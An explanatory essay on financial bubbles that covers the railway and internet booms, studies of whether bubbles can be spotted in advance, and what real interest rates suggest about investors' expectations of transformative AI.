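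Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, partly defends the investors. He compared established railways with 22 large companies in other industries, such as banks, canals and docks, in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Railway shares were significantly more expensive than the others, relative to current dividends, in 80 of those weeks. The difference disappeared once he accounted for each company's dividend growth over the next several years. Investors had paid extra for dividend growth that did occur, but they did not foresee what would happen after that.

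An 1845 investment pamphlet shows how such an error can arise. It explained that with interest at 4%, a railway share that pays £6 a year is worth £150. If the dividend later drops to £3, the same rule gives a value of £75.

Dividends dropped largely because of the boom. On the ten largest railways, receipts per mile rose by about 13% between 1843 and 1846. They then fell by about 31% between 1847 and 1850, as these companies more than doubled their mileage and new lines competed with old ones. Early profits had been high partly because there were few railways.

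Campbell's main result covers only railways already running in 1843, whereas much of the speculation was in new companies that had no dividends to compare. His method also uses dividends that nobody knew at the time, so investors may have been lucky rather than far-sighted. Still, he and Odlyzko agree that investors misjudged the longer term, though they disagree about whether the investors should have known better.

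Prices might also have fallen without anyone being wrong about profits. Investors can offset a technology's risks with other holdings while it is small, but not once much of the economy depends on it. They then demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this explanation in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* and found little evidence for it.

Investors in 1845 also had a recent reason to ignore sceptics, though their own railway boom proved unprofitable. Britain had been through a smaller railway boom in the 1830s, which *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes as wildly speculative but profitable. That boom seemed to have collapsed in 1837, but many of its lines later did well.

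Even the investors of 1845 were roughly right about how much Britain's railways would grow, but they expected the growth decades too soon. The network peaked in the early 1920s at about 24,000 miles, within the range they had hoped to see by 1851. Revenue reached £109 million in 1905. At 3% interest, a pound of profit that arrives 55 years late is worth only a fifth as much as one that arrives on time.

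During the railway boom, companies built rival lines where one would have been enough. This is one reason to doubt the common defence that Britain got its railways, whatever happened to the shareholders. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put that defence to Odlyzko and to the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner, who were less convinced.

### The internet boom

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, closed at 1,005 on August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and had fallen to 1,185 by September 23, 2002. The 77% fall wiped out $4.4 trillion, and the index did not regain its peak, after inflation, until January 2018, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. Someone who bought the index on the day of Netscape's debut was still 18% ahead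 in September 2002, before inflation. People who bought late or picked companies that failed lost the most.

One such company was the online toy shop eToys. Its revenue in 1999 was $30 million, about what the toy chain Toys "R" Us took in a single day. At $86 a share, investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, which earned $376 million that year. To justify that price at the same ratio of price to earnings, eToys would have had to earn about $510 million a year. It closed in March 2001, when its shares cost 9 cents. Its founder had predicted that the internet would put traditional toy shops out of business, and Toys "R" Us did eventually go bankrupt, but by then the customers had gone to Amazon and to general retailers such as Walmart.

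Some companies became more valuable just by changing their names. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, looked at companies that announced a new name ending in ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than normally expected. The gain was similar however much the company had to do with the internet, which suggests that investors weren't just treating the new name as a sign of a move into a promising business.

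A jump of that size would badly mislead anyone reading probabilities from share prices. The starting case in the first section's share table has a price of 30 dollars, which implies a 38% chance of success. A 74% gain raises the price to about 52 dollars and the implied chance to 75%, although nothing about the technology has changed. The gains showed no sign of reversing soon after the announcements, so a trader who bet against these companies could not count on quick profits.

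*DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) explains the high prices by disagreement among investors combined with obstacles to short selling, as in Miller's argument. It tests this idea using lock-ups, which typically stopped insiders from selling for around six months after an internet company first sold shares to the public. Insiders typically held about 80% of the company's shares at that point, so the end of a lock-up put many more shares on the market on a date that everyone knew in advance.

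Those extra shares should lower the price even if nobody changes their mind about the company, just as short selling did in the earlier example with ten investors. Ofek and Richardson found that after lock-ups ended, internet shares underperformed by as much as 33% on average over the long run. They link the crash of 2000 to an unprecedented number of expiring lock-ups and to sales by insiders.

The link between expiring lock-ups and the crash looks doubtful. *Downward Sloping Demand Curves*, by Schultz, examines the five weeks in March and April 2000 when internet shares lost 58%. Shares collapsed whether or not their lock-ups had expired, and the number of lock-ups ending on a given day had almost no effect on internet shares' overall performance that day. Insider sales may still have lowered the prices of particular companies over time, but they do not explain why the whole group fell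 at once. Amateur investors were also not solely responsible for the overpricing, since hedge funds were buying too.

The internet delivered most of what enthusiasts had promised, including online shopping, banking and easy access to information, but they were often wrong about the timing. Executives at the telecoms company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over five years, traffic would grow about 300,000-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. Telecoms companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre networks in the US, far more than demand could support. Like the railway builders, they did little to check how much traffic their networks would carry.

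Investors did even worse at guessing who would profit. In February 2000, they valued each Yahoo customer three times as highly as each Amazon customer. Yahoo considered search so unimportant that it paid outside companies, eventually including Google, to provide it. Google's founders had argued in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines against their users, but they later built the company on advertising. Google did not go public until 2004, so an investor who foresaw in March 2000 that search advertising would be enormously profitable could not have bought its shares on the stock market.

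### Who keeps the gains

Customers usually get most of the value of an innovation. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, its rivals copy the method and cut their prices, until little of the saving is left as profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators since the Second World War have kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. They captured about 7% at first but lost most of that as their advantage wore off.

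Nordhaus used this 2.2% figure to test the share prices of the late 1990s. If productivity growth in the "new economy", then about 5% of US output, had jumped from 5% to 15% a year, and companies could keep 90% of the benefit, their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion. That is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 2.2%, their shares should have risen by about $150 billion. Investors could therefore have been right about the jump in productivity growth and still have pushed share prices up forty times too much.

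A technology that is almost certain to work can be a bad investment for the same reason. Imagine one with a 95% chance of success that would be worth $1 trillion to society in ten years. Investors expect its makers to keep 10% of that, or $100 billion. With a discount rate of 4%, they will pay

$$\frac{0.95\times 100}{1.04^{10}}\approx 64\ \text{billion dollars}.$$

The technology succeeds, but competition leaves the makers with 2.2%, or $22 billion. Investors have lost about two-thirds of their money. If they had known the makers' share in advance, they would have paid about $14 billion. If they had also been certain that the technology would work, they would have paid less than $1 billion more. An analyst who knew the true share and saw the companies selling for $64 billion would calculate a "probability" of success above 400%.

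The 2.2% is an average over a whole economy and half a century, so it is a poor guide to any one company. A firm with strong patents, or a product that gets more useful as more people use it, can keep far more of the value it creates. Investors in a boom may pay high prices because each hopes to own shares in such a firm.

There is some evidence that investors overvalued innovations during past bubbles. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied more than a million patents. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, although the innovation hurt their profits. Haddad and colleagues explain this with a model in which investors disagree about which firms will succeed.

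Suppose ten companies are competing for a market that will be worth $10 billion to a single winner. Each company's enthusiasts give it a 30% chance of winning and set its price at $3 billion. The ten companies then cost $30 billion in total, three times as much as the prize. Each 30% looks reasonable by itself, so an analyst who looked at only one company would miss that the chances add up to 300%.

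A mania that hurts shareholders may still benefit society. Morck (2021) argues in *Kindleberger Cycles* that companies do too little research because society gains far more from it than they do, and that a mania that pours money into a new technology could offset some of that shortfall. But the money does not always go where society needs it, as overbuilt fibre networks and duplicate railway lines show.

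### Technologies with and without bubbles

Railways and the internet are famous because their booms were so large. To avoid choosing only busts, Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and asked which had set off speculation. They found booms and busts in radio, and milder ones in television and the telephone. They found no speculation in insulin, even though it transformed the treatment of sick children, and no boom in lasers or polyester.

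They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- It is unclear which companies or ways of doing business will make money.
- Investors can buy "pure plays", meaning companies whose fortunes depend closely on the new technology.
- A simple, exciting story leads people to similar beliefs about the future.
- Many inexperienced investors are able to buy in.

When nobody knows who will profit from a new technology, investors can find a plausible story for every company, and the whole industry can become expensive. In radio's early years, they could bet on broadcasters, set makers or transmitter makers. They had fewer choices in telephones once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents. A dramatic event often helps a story spread. In aviation, 127 companies sold shares to the public after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927.

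Electric lighting allows a closer comparison, because investors in two cities reacted differently to the same invention. In 1879, Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. Local businessmen who knew Brush financed his company, and its shares rarely changed hands. In London, the exchange listed small companies readily and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could buy shares they could not yet pay for. British investors put about £7 million into electrical companies in the first five months of 1882, and the boom collapsed that May. The contrast suggests that easy trading contributed to the boom, though London and Cleveland differed in other ways too. For instance, Parliament had given British lighting companies local monopolies that were due to expire after a fixed number of years.

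The role of inexperienced investors is harder to establish. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices entered the market and a recognisable story accompanied it, so novices and bubbles are partly linked by definition. It would be more informative to know whether an influx of novices predicts booms and busts of any kind. The railway boom of the 1840s, which predates their sample, fits the novice condition poorly. Few of its recorded investors were clearly naive, and railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

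After settling on the four conditions, Goldfarb and Kirsch tried their framework on 30 newer technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. That is a fairer test than explaining cases they already knew. They acknowledge that some technologies met the conditions and never had a bubble. Their original list consists of innovations that economists later judged important, so it mostly leaves out technologies that failed. Although it includes cases like radio, where investors overpaid for a technology that succeeded, it can't be used to estimate how often they overpay for something that never works.

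### Information in the prices of the 1920s

The boom in radio shares was part of a wider stock market boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Allowing for dividends, the share did not regain its 1929 price until the 1960s, when RCA was making most of its money from television.

Yet investors in the 1920s paid more for companies with better inventions. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, studied how the stock market valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939 and found that patents added more to share prices in the 1920s than in the 1910s. Nicholas judged an invention's quality partly by how often later patents cited it. Investors could not have looked up those citations at the time, so they had recognised some of the important inventions before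 later patents cited them.

If investors had been especially deluded about technology, the crash should have reduced the value of patents more than the value of factories and machines. Nicholas found no significant difference. High-technology companies also earned about the same returns as low-technology ones for most of the 1930s, so neither group seems to have been clearly mispriced relative to the other. These findings are averages, and individual stocks could do much worse, as RCA did when it fell 97%. The findings also concern relative prices. An analyst in 1929 could have learned something from the stock market about which companies had the best inventions, but would have been badly misled about how much all of those companies were worth.

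## Can a bubble be told from a reasonable bet before it ends?

RCA's shares lost 97% of their value after 1929, but that alone does not show the buyers were foolish. Reasonable bets can lose, and people mostly remember the booms that ended badly. Fama therefore defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) test whether anyone can predict such declines. The main obstacle is that a very high price can be fair if the future is uncertain enough.

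### Why uncertain growth raises a price

A company that grows 8% a year for 15 years will end up 3.2 times its present size. Suppose instead that it has an equal chance of growing 16% a year or not at all. The average growth rate is still 8%, but the company will end up either 9.3 times its present size or no larger, which averages 5.1 times. Compounding makes the gain from fast growth bigger than the loss from no growth, so the company with uncertain growth is worth about 60% more.

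Pástor and Veronesi (2002), in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability*, built a theory of share prices on this effect. In its simplest form, a company pays no dividends for *T* years, and investors' estimates of its average growth rate follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. Its expected size at the end, relative to today, is

$$E\left[e^{gT}\right]=e^{mT}\times e^{\sigma^{2}T^{2}/2}.$$

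The first factor is the size the company would reach if it were certain to grow at the mean rate. The second is the extra value from uncertainty about that rate. Over 15 years, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points multiplies the expected value by 1.11, and one of 8 points multiplies it by 2.05. In the 8-point case, an analyst who ignored the uncertainty would overestimate the growth investors expect by almost five points a year.

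Most buyers at such a price will be disappointed, even though the price is fair. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the company earns less than investors required in about 73% of outcomes, and the best tenth of outcomes provides nearly half of the expected value.

The price can also fall sharply without bad news about growth. If investors become surer of their growth forecast, and its standard deviation drops from 8 points to 3 while the mean stays the same, the price falls by 46%. Nobody can profit by predicting this, because some companies will turn out to grow much faster than the forecast, and their gains make up for the other companies' losses. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) uses this reasoning to predict that AI shares will become cheaper relative to profits as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

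### How much uncertainty did the Nasdaq need?

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), Pástor and Veronesi asked whether uncertainty about growth could justify technology share prices at their peak. They start with a share that costs 50 times next year's dividend when investors require a 20% return. If investors know the dividend's growth rate, it has to be 18% a year forever to justify that price. If they are uncertain about the rate, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average only has to be 13.06%.

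This illustration depends heavily on the highest growth rates in its range, which extends to 19.99%, just below the 20% at which the formula gives an infinite price. Rates above 19% have a 7% chance but account for about 62% of the share's value, and no company can grow at 19% forever.

Their full model avoids this problem by assuming that competition eliminates unusually high profits after an average of 20 years. On March 10, 2000, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value, which is roughly their recorded assets minus their debts. The table shows the model's results if investors require shares in general to return 3 percentage points a year more than safe assets, and expect Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges.

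| Uncertainty about Nasdaq's average profitability | Price relative to book value | Yearly volatility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.87 | 25% |
| 3 points | 7.41 | 40% |
| 3.38 points | 8.55 | 47% |
| Actual figures in 2000 | 8.55 | 41% to 47% |

Pástor and Veronesi chose an uncertainty of 3.38 points to match the price, so volatility is a separate check on the model, and the model passes it. Companies whose prices implied more uncertainty also tended to have more volatile shares. Pástor and Veronesi do not claim that investors were fully rational, only that the prices don't prove they weren't.

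But the result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody could verify in 2000. If competition took 15 years to arrive instead of 20, investors would have had to expect Nasdaq companies to earn about 5 extra percentage points a year. Amazon and the travel site Priceline, which were losing a lot of money, needed about 10 points each.

Volatility is also a weak test of rationality, because Scheinkman and Xiong's model of overconfident traders predicts it too. A better test would measure uncertainty without using share prices. Martijn Cremers and An Yan proposed another test of the theory in 2016. Pástor and Veronesi disputed that test in *Uncertainty and Valuations* (2016) but agreed that economists need to think harder about measurement.

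### How good news can end in a bust

The extra value from uncertainty disappears once so much of the economy depends on a technology that investors can no longer spread its risk. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) showed that this change can produce a boom and bust even if investors made no earlier mistake.

Take a share that will be worth 200 dollars if a technology proves very productive and 50 dollars if it doesn't, and leave interest aside. At first the technology is a niche product with a 30% chance of success, so the share costs 95 dollars. Good results then raise the chance to 50% and the price to 125 dollars. Next, businesses everywhere adopt the technology. Success would now make everyone richer, so suppose a dollar would be worth half as much after a success as after a failure. The price becomes

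$$\frac{0.5\times0.5\times200+0.5\times50}{0.5\times0.5+0.5}=100\ \text{dollars}.$$

The price has risen by 32% and then fallen by 20%, although the chance of success never went down.

In the full model, the economy tries a technology on a small scale and adopts it only if the results are good enough. Pástor and Veronesi simulated this process 50,000 times, and the economy adopted the technology in about 2% of the runs. In those runs, the pioneering companies' shares typically rose and then fell. In a version designed to resemble the internet's spread, their market value grew fivefold and then halved. Yet across all 50,000 runs, investors earned the returns they had expected. The bust looks predictable only if one leaves out the technologies that were not adopted.

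The model predicts that as adoption nears, the pioneers' shares will move more closely with the rest of the market and both groups will become more volatile. When shares on the older exchanges moved by 1%, the Nasdaq typically moved by about 1% in 1997 but 2% by mid-2002. Volatility peaked in 2002 as well, and US productivity growth then rose from 1% a year to 2.5% in 2004. American railway shares also became more sensitive to the rest of the market in the 1850s, when railways were spreading west of the Mississippi.

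This evidence fits the model, but it also fits overpricing. If investors had paid too much for internet shares, the collapse could have lowered the prices of other shares too and made the two groups move together. Faster productivity growth shows that the internet was useful, but most people who call the boom a bubble accept that. Pástor and Veronesi also infer the date of adoption partly from the price patterns that the model is supposed to explain.

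Their two accounts of the Nasdaq crash are hard to combine, too. In the 2009 model, prices fall despite good news about the technology because investors demand higher returns. The 2004 paper instead attributes the crash to bad news about profits. In that model, the fall in Nasdaq companies' return on book value from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000 was enough to cut their expected advantage over older companies from 3 points a year to 0.9.

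Investors' expectations of returns would help distinguish rational booms from mispricing. In the 2009 model, investors should expect higher returns as the risk spreads and prices fall. The surveys that Greenwood and Shleifer collected show that investors instead expect lower returns when prices fall. Actual returns provide another test, because if booms are fair bets, shares should afterwards earn about what their risk warrants, on average across all booms, including those that never crashed.

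### What followed past booms

Greenwood and colleagues studied run-ups in the share prices of US industries from 1926 to 2014. They counted an industry as having a run-up if its shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a return of at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any later high within the next two years. Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash.

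They then varied the size of the run-up and repeated the exercise with broader sectors in other countries.

| Minimum run-up over two years | US industries that crashed | International sectors that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

For comparison, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14% in the US and 24% abroad. Volatile shares crash more often anyway, but a run-up predicted more crashes even among equally volatile industries.

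Average returns were much harder to predict. In the two years after a 100% run-up, the US industries did about as well as the overall market. Those that crashed lost an average of 42%, while the others gained 46%. The industries that crashed had first risen another 30% over about half a year, so even a correct warning came early. Returns were worse after run-ups of 150%, trailing Treasury bills by 28 percentage points over two years, but that figure comes from only 15 cases and the statistical evidence is marginal.

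Several features helped to separate the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't:

- Volatility had risen over the previous year.
- Many companies had issued new shares.
- Younger companies' shares had risen more than older ones'.
- Most of the price rise had come recently.
- The whole stock market was expensive relative to past earnings.

Trading was equally heavy in the run-ups that crashed and those that never did, so it did not help distinguish them, although models of speculative resale predict heavy trading in bubbles. Sales growth did not distinguish them in the US either.

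Most of the useful features also predicted low returns, which is a problem for the rational account. High uncertainty could explain why prices were volatile and young companies were popular, but it shouldn't make later returns predictably poor. Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven features, so some could have seemed useful by chance, but several remained statistically significant after a correction for this.

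Still, the 40 US run-ups are not all independent cases. Four were technology industries in the late 1990s, and several others belonged to the boom of the 1920s. Even if all the cases were independent, 12 crashes in 15 run-ups would be compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Greenwood and colleagues also chose most of the features from earlier accounts of bubbles, and some of those bubbles are in their own data. The international results are a fairer test, though many of those run-ups belonged to the same worldwide booms.

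Whole stock markets seem to crash less often after a boom. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) examined 41 national markets from 1900 to 2014, adjusting for inflation. A market that doubles and then halves loses its entire gain.

| Starting point | Had halved after one year | Had halved after five years | Had doubled after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market doubled in one year (58 cases) | 6.9% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
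| Market doubled over three years (346 cases) | 4.6% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| All years | 2.1% | 8.5% | 16.9% |

Goetzmann concludes that most booms do not end in a crash and that investors who flee every boom miss large gains. But a market that doubled in a single year was three times as likely to halve in the next.

The five-year figures also leave out some large crashes because they compare only the start and end of the period. The US market doubled in the three years to 1928 and had lost 60% by the end of 1931. But by the end of 1933 it had recovered to 64% of its 1928 level, so the five-year figures do not include the Great Crash. Of the 58 markets in Goetzmann's data that doubled in one year, 16 (28%) ended at least one of the next five years below half their peak-year level.

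Much of the remaining gap between the two studies comes from how they define a crash. If an industry's shares double, rise another 30% and then fall 40%, Greenwood and colleagues count a crash, although the shares still cost 56% more than before the boom. Goetzmann would count a crash only if the shares lost at least half of their value after doubling. National markets also contain many industries, which rarely all collapse together. Neither study measures how often the technology behind a boom failed, so a 53% chance of a crash does not mean a 53% chance that the technology won't work.

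### Adding up the winners

Another way to look for mispricing is to compare the combined market value of rival companies with the most they could earn between them. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argue that large new markets attract entrepreneurs and investors who are each too confident of winning. Their examples are online shopping, online advertising and cannabis. Damodaran says in excessreturnspod's *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, "You have to be overconfident to be an entrepreneur." Pessimists don't offset this overconfidence because they never start or fund a company.

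Each company's price can look reasonable by itself even when the total is impossible, as in the earlier example of ten companies competing for one market. If the market will be worth 100 billion dollars to a single winner, a price of 25 billion implies a 25% chance of winning, ignoring discounting. At that price, all ten companies together cost 250 billion, so someone who bought them all would be certain to lose 150 billion.

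The test does not require knowing which company will win. It also rules out one common excuse for high prices, because uncertainty about the winner can justify a high price for one company but can't raise the value of all ten together.

Real companies rarely compete for a single prize, so an analyst has to work backwards from their prices to the sales they would need. If investors require 10% a year, companies worth 250 billion dollars today need to be worth about 650 billion in ten years, assuming they pay no dividends. At 20 times earnings, that requires yearly profits of 32 billion dollars. With a 10% profit margin, they would need sales of 324 billion. If the whole market will have sales of only 130 billion, the prices are again about 2.5 times too high. This result depends on the assumptions, and a profit margin of 25% would eliminate the excess.

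The total can also mislead when companies have other businesses. Part of Amazon's value, for example, comes from outside online shopping. If the companies own shares in each other, the total counts some of the value twice. Even a reasonable total doesn't prove that prices are fair, because the eventual winner may not be on the stock market yet, as Google was not in March 2000.

The test is weakest when the market might become much larger. Suppose the market in the example has a 90% chance of being worth 100 billion dollars and a 10% chance of being worth 1.6 trillion. Its expected value is then 90 + 160 = 250 billion dollars, so ten equally promising companies could each be worth 25 billion without being overpriced. Anyone who claims the shares are overpriced would have to show that the chance of the larger market is well below 10%.

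## What do interest rates say about transformative AI?

A government bond, unlike a share, pays the same whichever companies profit from a new technology. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates are therefore a better gauge than share prices of whether investors expect transformative AI. The paper defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

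People who expect to be much richer or dead next year have little or no reason to save, so either belief should push up real interest rates.

### The calculation for one year

Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to people once they spend twice as much (logarithmic utility), and they value next year at 99% of this year. Let *G* be next year's spending divided by this year's. The real interest rate *r* then satisfies

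$$1+r=\frac{1}{0.99\times E[1/G]},$$

where 0.99/*G* is the stochastic discount factor and counts as zero if nobody survives.

If everyone is sure that spending will grow by 2%, the rate is 1.02/0.99 − 1, or 3.0%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that it will grow by 30% instead:

$$1+r=\frac{1}{0.99\times(0.9/1.02+0.1/1.30)}=1.053.$$

The rate rises to 5.3%. If the 10% chance is of extinction, the second term in the brackets disappears and the rate is 14.5%.

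Over one year, extinction has a much larger effect than 30% growth, because an extra dollar would still be worth about 77% as much to people after that growth. Over longer periods the difference nearly vanishes. Ten years of 30% growth would make people 14 times as rich, and an extra dollar would then be worth only 7 cents to them.

### What the yield at the end of 2022 ruled out

30-year US inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022. In an online post soon afterwards, Chow and colleagues compared this yield with what their model predicts if investors expect transformative AI by various dates. The model assumes growth of 1.8% a year without such AI, and a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth if it arrives.

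| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The 45% case, which follows forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives a real rate of 5.9%, while real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. Raising the assumed chance that AI is deadly from zero to 100% only moves the result from 5.8% to 6.3%. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

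The model is better at ruling out extreme beliefs than at measuring moderate ones. Without transformative AI, it predicts a real rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual yield. Chow and colleagues blame the model's simplicity and rely on the differences between its predictions, not their level. But the error is larger than the effect the model predicts from a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The 30-year real rate had also risen by two points during 2022, which they attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A yield of 1.6% is therefore hard to reconcile with a 50% chance by 2032, but it could easily be consistent with a 10% or 20% chance by 2043.

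A low yield is also weak evidence against AI that is powerful but doesn't cause explosive growth. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that US growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. AI could take over a large share of office work without pushing growth anywhere near 30%.

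Neither explosive growth nor extinction had occurred by December 2026. That fits the market's implied forecast, but someone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 would also have put the chance of this outcome at about half.

### Do real rates rise with expected growth?

Chow and colleagues checked the theory against surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries over about 30 years. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth over the next decade went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they had to subtract expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, the figure was only 0.2. They put more trust in comparisons of how growth forecasts and real rates changed over time, which gave estimates from 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53.

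Logarithmic utility predicts a figure of 1. Even at 0.53, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points, which would be easy to notice. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, since no country in the sample had growth forecasts like that. Changes in growth forecasts also explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so other factors explain most of it in ordinary times.

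Earlier studies, many using short-term rates, often found a weak or even negative link between interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues reply that short-term rates mix two effects. A central bank that pushes real rates up slows the economy for a year or two, whereas faster growth over decades raises real rates. This is a good reason to prefer long-term bonds, although inflation-linked ones have existed for only a few decades.

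There is much less evidence on extinction, because nobody can measure how its risk has changed over time. The closest evidence is on how people respond to news about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less. However, a medical diagnosis is easier to act on than a disputed forecast about AI.

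### When AI could lower interest rates

The risk of a disaster that people would survive lowers interest rates and can cancel the predicted rise. Replacing the boom in the one-year example with a 10% chance that spending halves lowers the rate from 3.0% to −6.7%. Adding a 10% chance of extinction brings the rate back up to 2.6%, so an economy with a one-in-five chance of disaster would have nearly the same interest rate as one with no such risk.

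Chow and colleagues accept that uncertainty can lower rates. If the logarithm of spending growth follows a bell curve with mean *g* and variance *V*, logarithmic utility gives approximately

$$r=0.01+g-\tfrac{1}{2}V.$$

The variance has to rise by 0.06 to offset a rise of three percentage points in *g*. Starting from no uncertainty, that requires a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points in a single year's growth. Ordinary doubt about growth cannot produce that much variance, but a real chance of losing one's livelihood might.

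Another objection is that if AI replaces workers, people who live on wages may need their savings more than ever, even while the economy booms. Chow and colleagues answer that rates depend mostly on wealthy people. Even if only a small elite became very rich, its members would want to spend some of that wealth early, and their borrowing would push rates up. They add that growth of 30% a year is hard to imagine without benefits across the whole economy.

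A 2026 model by Caleb Maresca challenges this reply. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The rate falls because people who depend on wages and cannot invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" and put those savings into safe assets, according to the explanation quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*.

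A simplified example shows how fast growth and a zero rate can coexist. Workers and shareholders each spend 50 dollars this year. Next year, workers expect to spend 49.50 and shareholders 61.50, so total spending rises by 11%. With the same preferences as before, workers are willing to lend at an interest rate of 0.99/0.99 − 1, or zero. Shareholders would lend only at 24% or more.

Shareholders in this example would want to borrow from workers at a zero interest rate, and if they could borrow freely, they would push the rate up, as Chow and colleagues expect. A near-zero rate can last only if risk or borrowing limits keep them from borrowing more. In Maresca's model, shares are expected to return over 20 percentage points a year more than safe assets, up from 6 points before AI. Whether the model is right therefore depends largely on whether wealthy investors would forgo such a large extra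 return.

According to the abstract, the effect on bond yields is negative but small at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI quickly. If so, yields could look ordinary even if investors strongly believed that AGI was coming.

A similar mechanism may have operated before AI became a concern. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* models a long fall in real interest rates as a result of unstable wages and a shrinking group of shareholders, both of which increase demand for safe assets.

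### A race to own the machines

Maresca (2025) reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the paper's model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and households share the income from AI labour according to how much capital they own that day. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of this income.

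Capital then earns an ordinary return and also gives its owner a claim to future income that a bond does not provide. Suppose 100 dollars of capital earns 3 dollars a year, and there is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year and makes the claim worth 350 dollars. Ignoring risk, the claim adds 7 dollars to the average return, so nobody would lend 100 dollars for less than 10 dollars of interest.

The table shows the interest rates in the model's first year, using two sets of forecasts of when AI will arrive.

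| AI forecasts | Does capital bring AI income? | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.3% | 12.5% |

In the model, all households start with equal wealth and save at the same rate, so none gets ahead of the others. They would be better off if they could agree to save less. At first they save about 80% of economic output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

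The two models differ mainly in who can buy a stake in AI. If everyone can, safe bonds have to pay much more to attract lenders, but if many workers can't, they put their savings into safe bonds instead and the rate falls. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range, from near zero to 16%, is too wide to infer a probability of transformative AI from a yield without first deciding how many savers are shut out of the gains.

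Two other assumptions about people could break the link between growth and rates. If people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the second, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought treatments and experiences that money cannot buy today, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich people became. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions, but point out that the prospect of extinction would raise rates in either case.

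### Could traders profit by correcting the rate?

Chow and colleagues argue that if bond yields are too low, traders are missing a large profit. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when they wrote. A rise of three percentage points in yields would cut the value of those bonds by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Roughly half of that loss would be on bonds with more than ten years to run, so traders who had sold those bonds short before the rise could share a gain of about $1 trillion.

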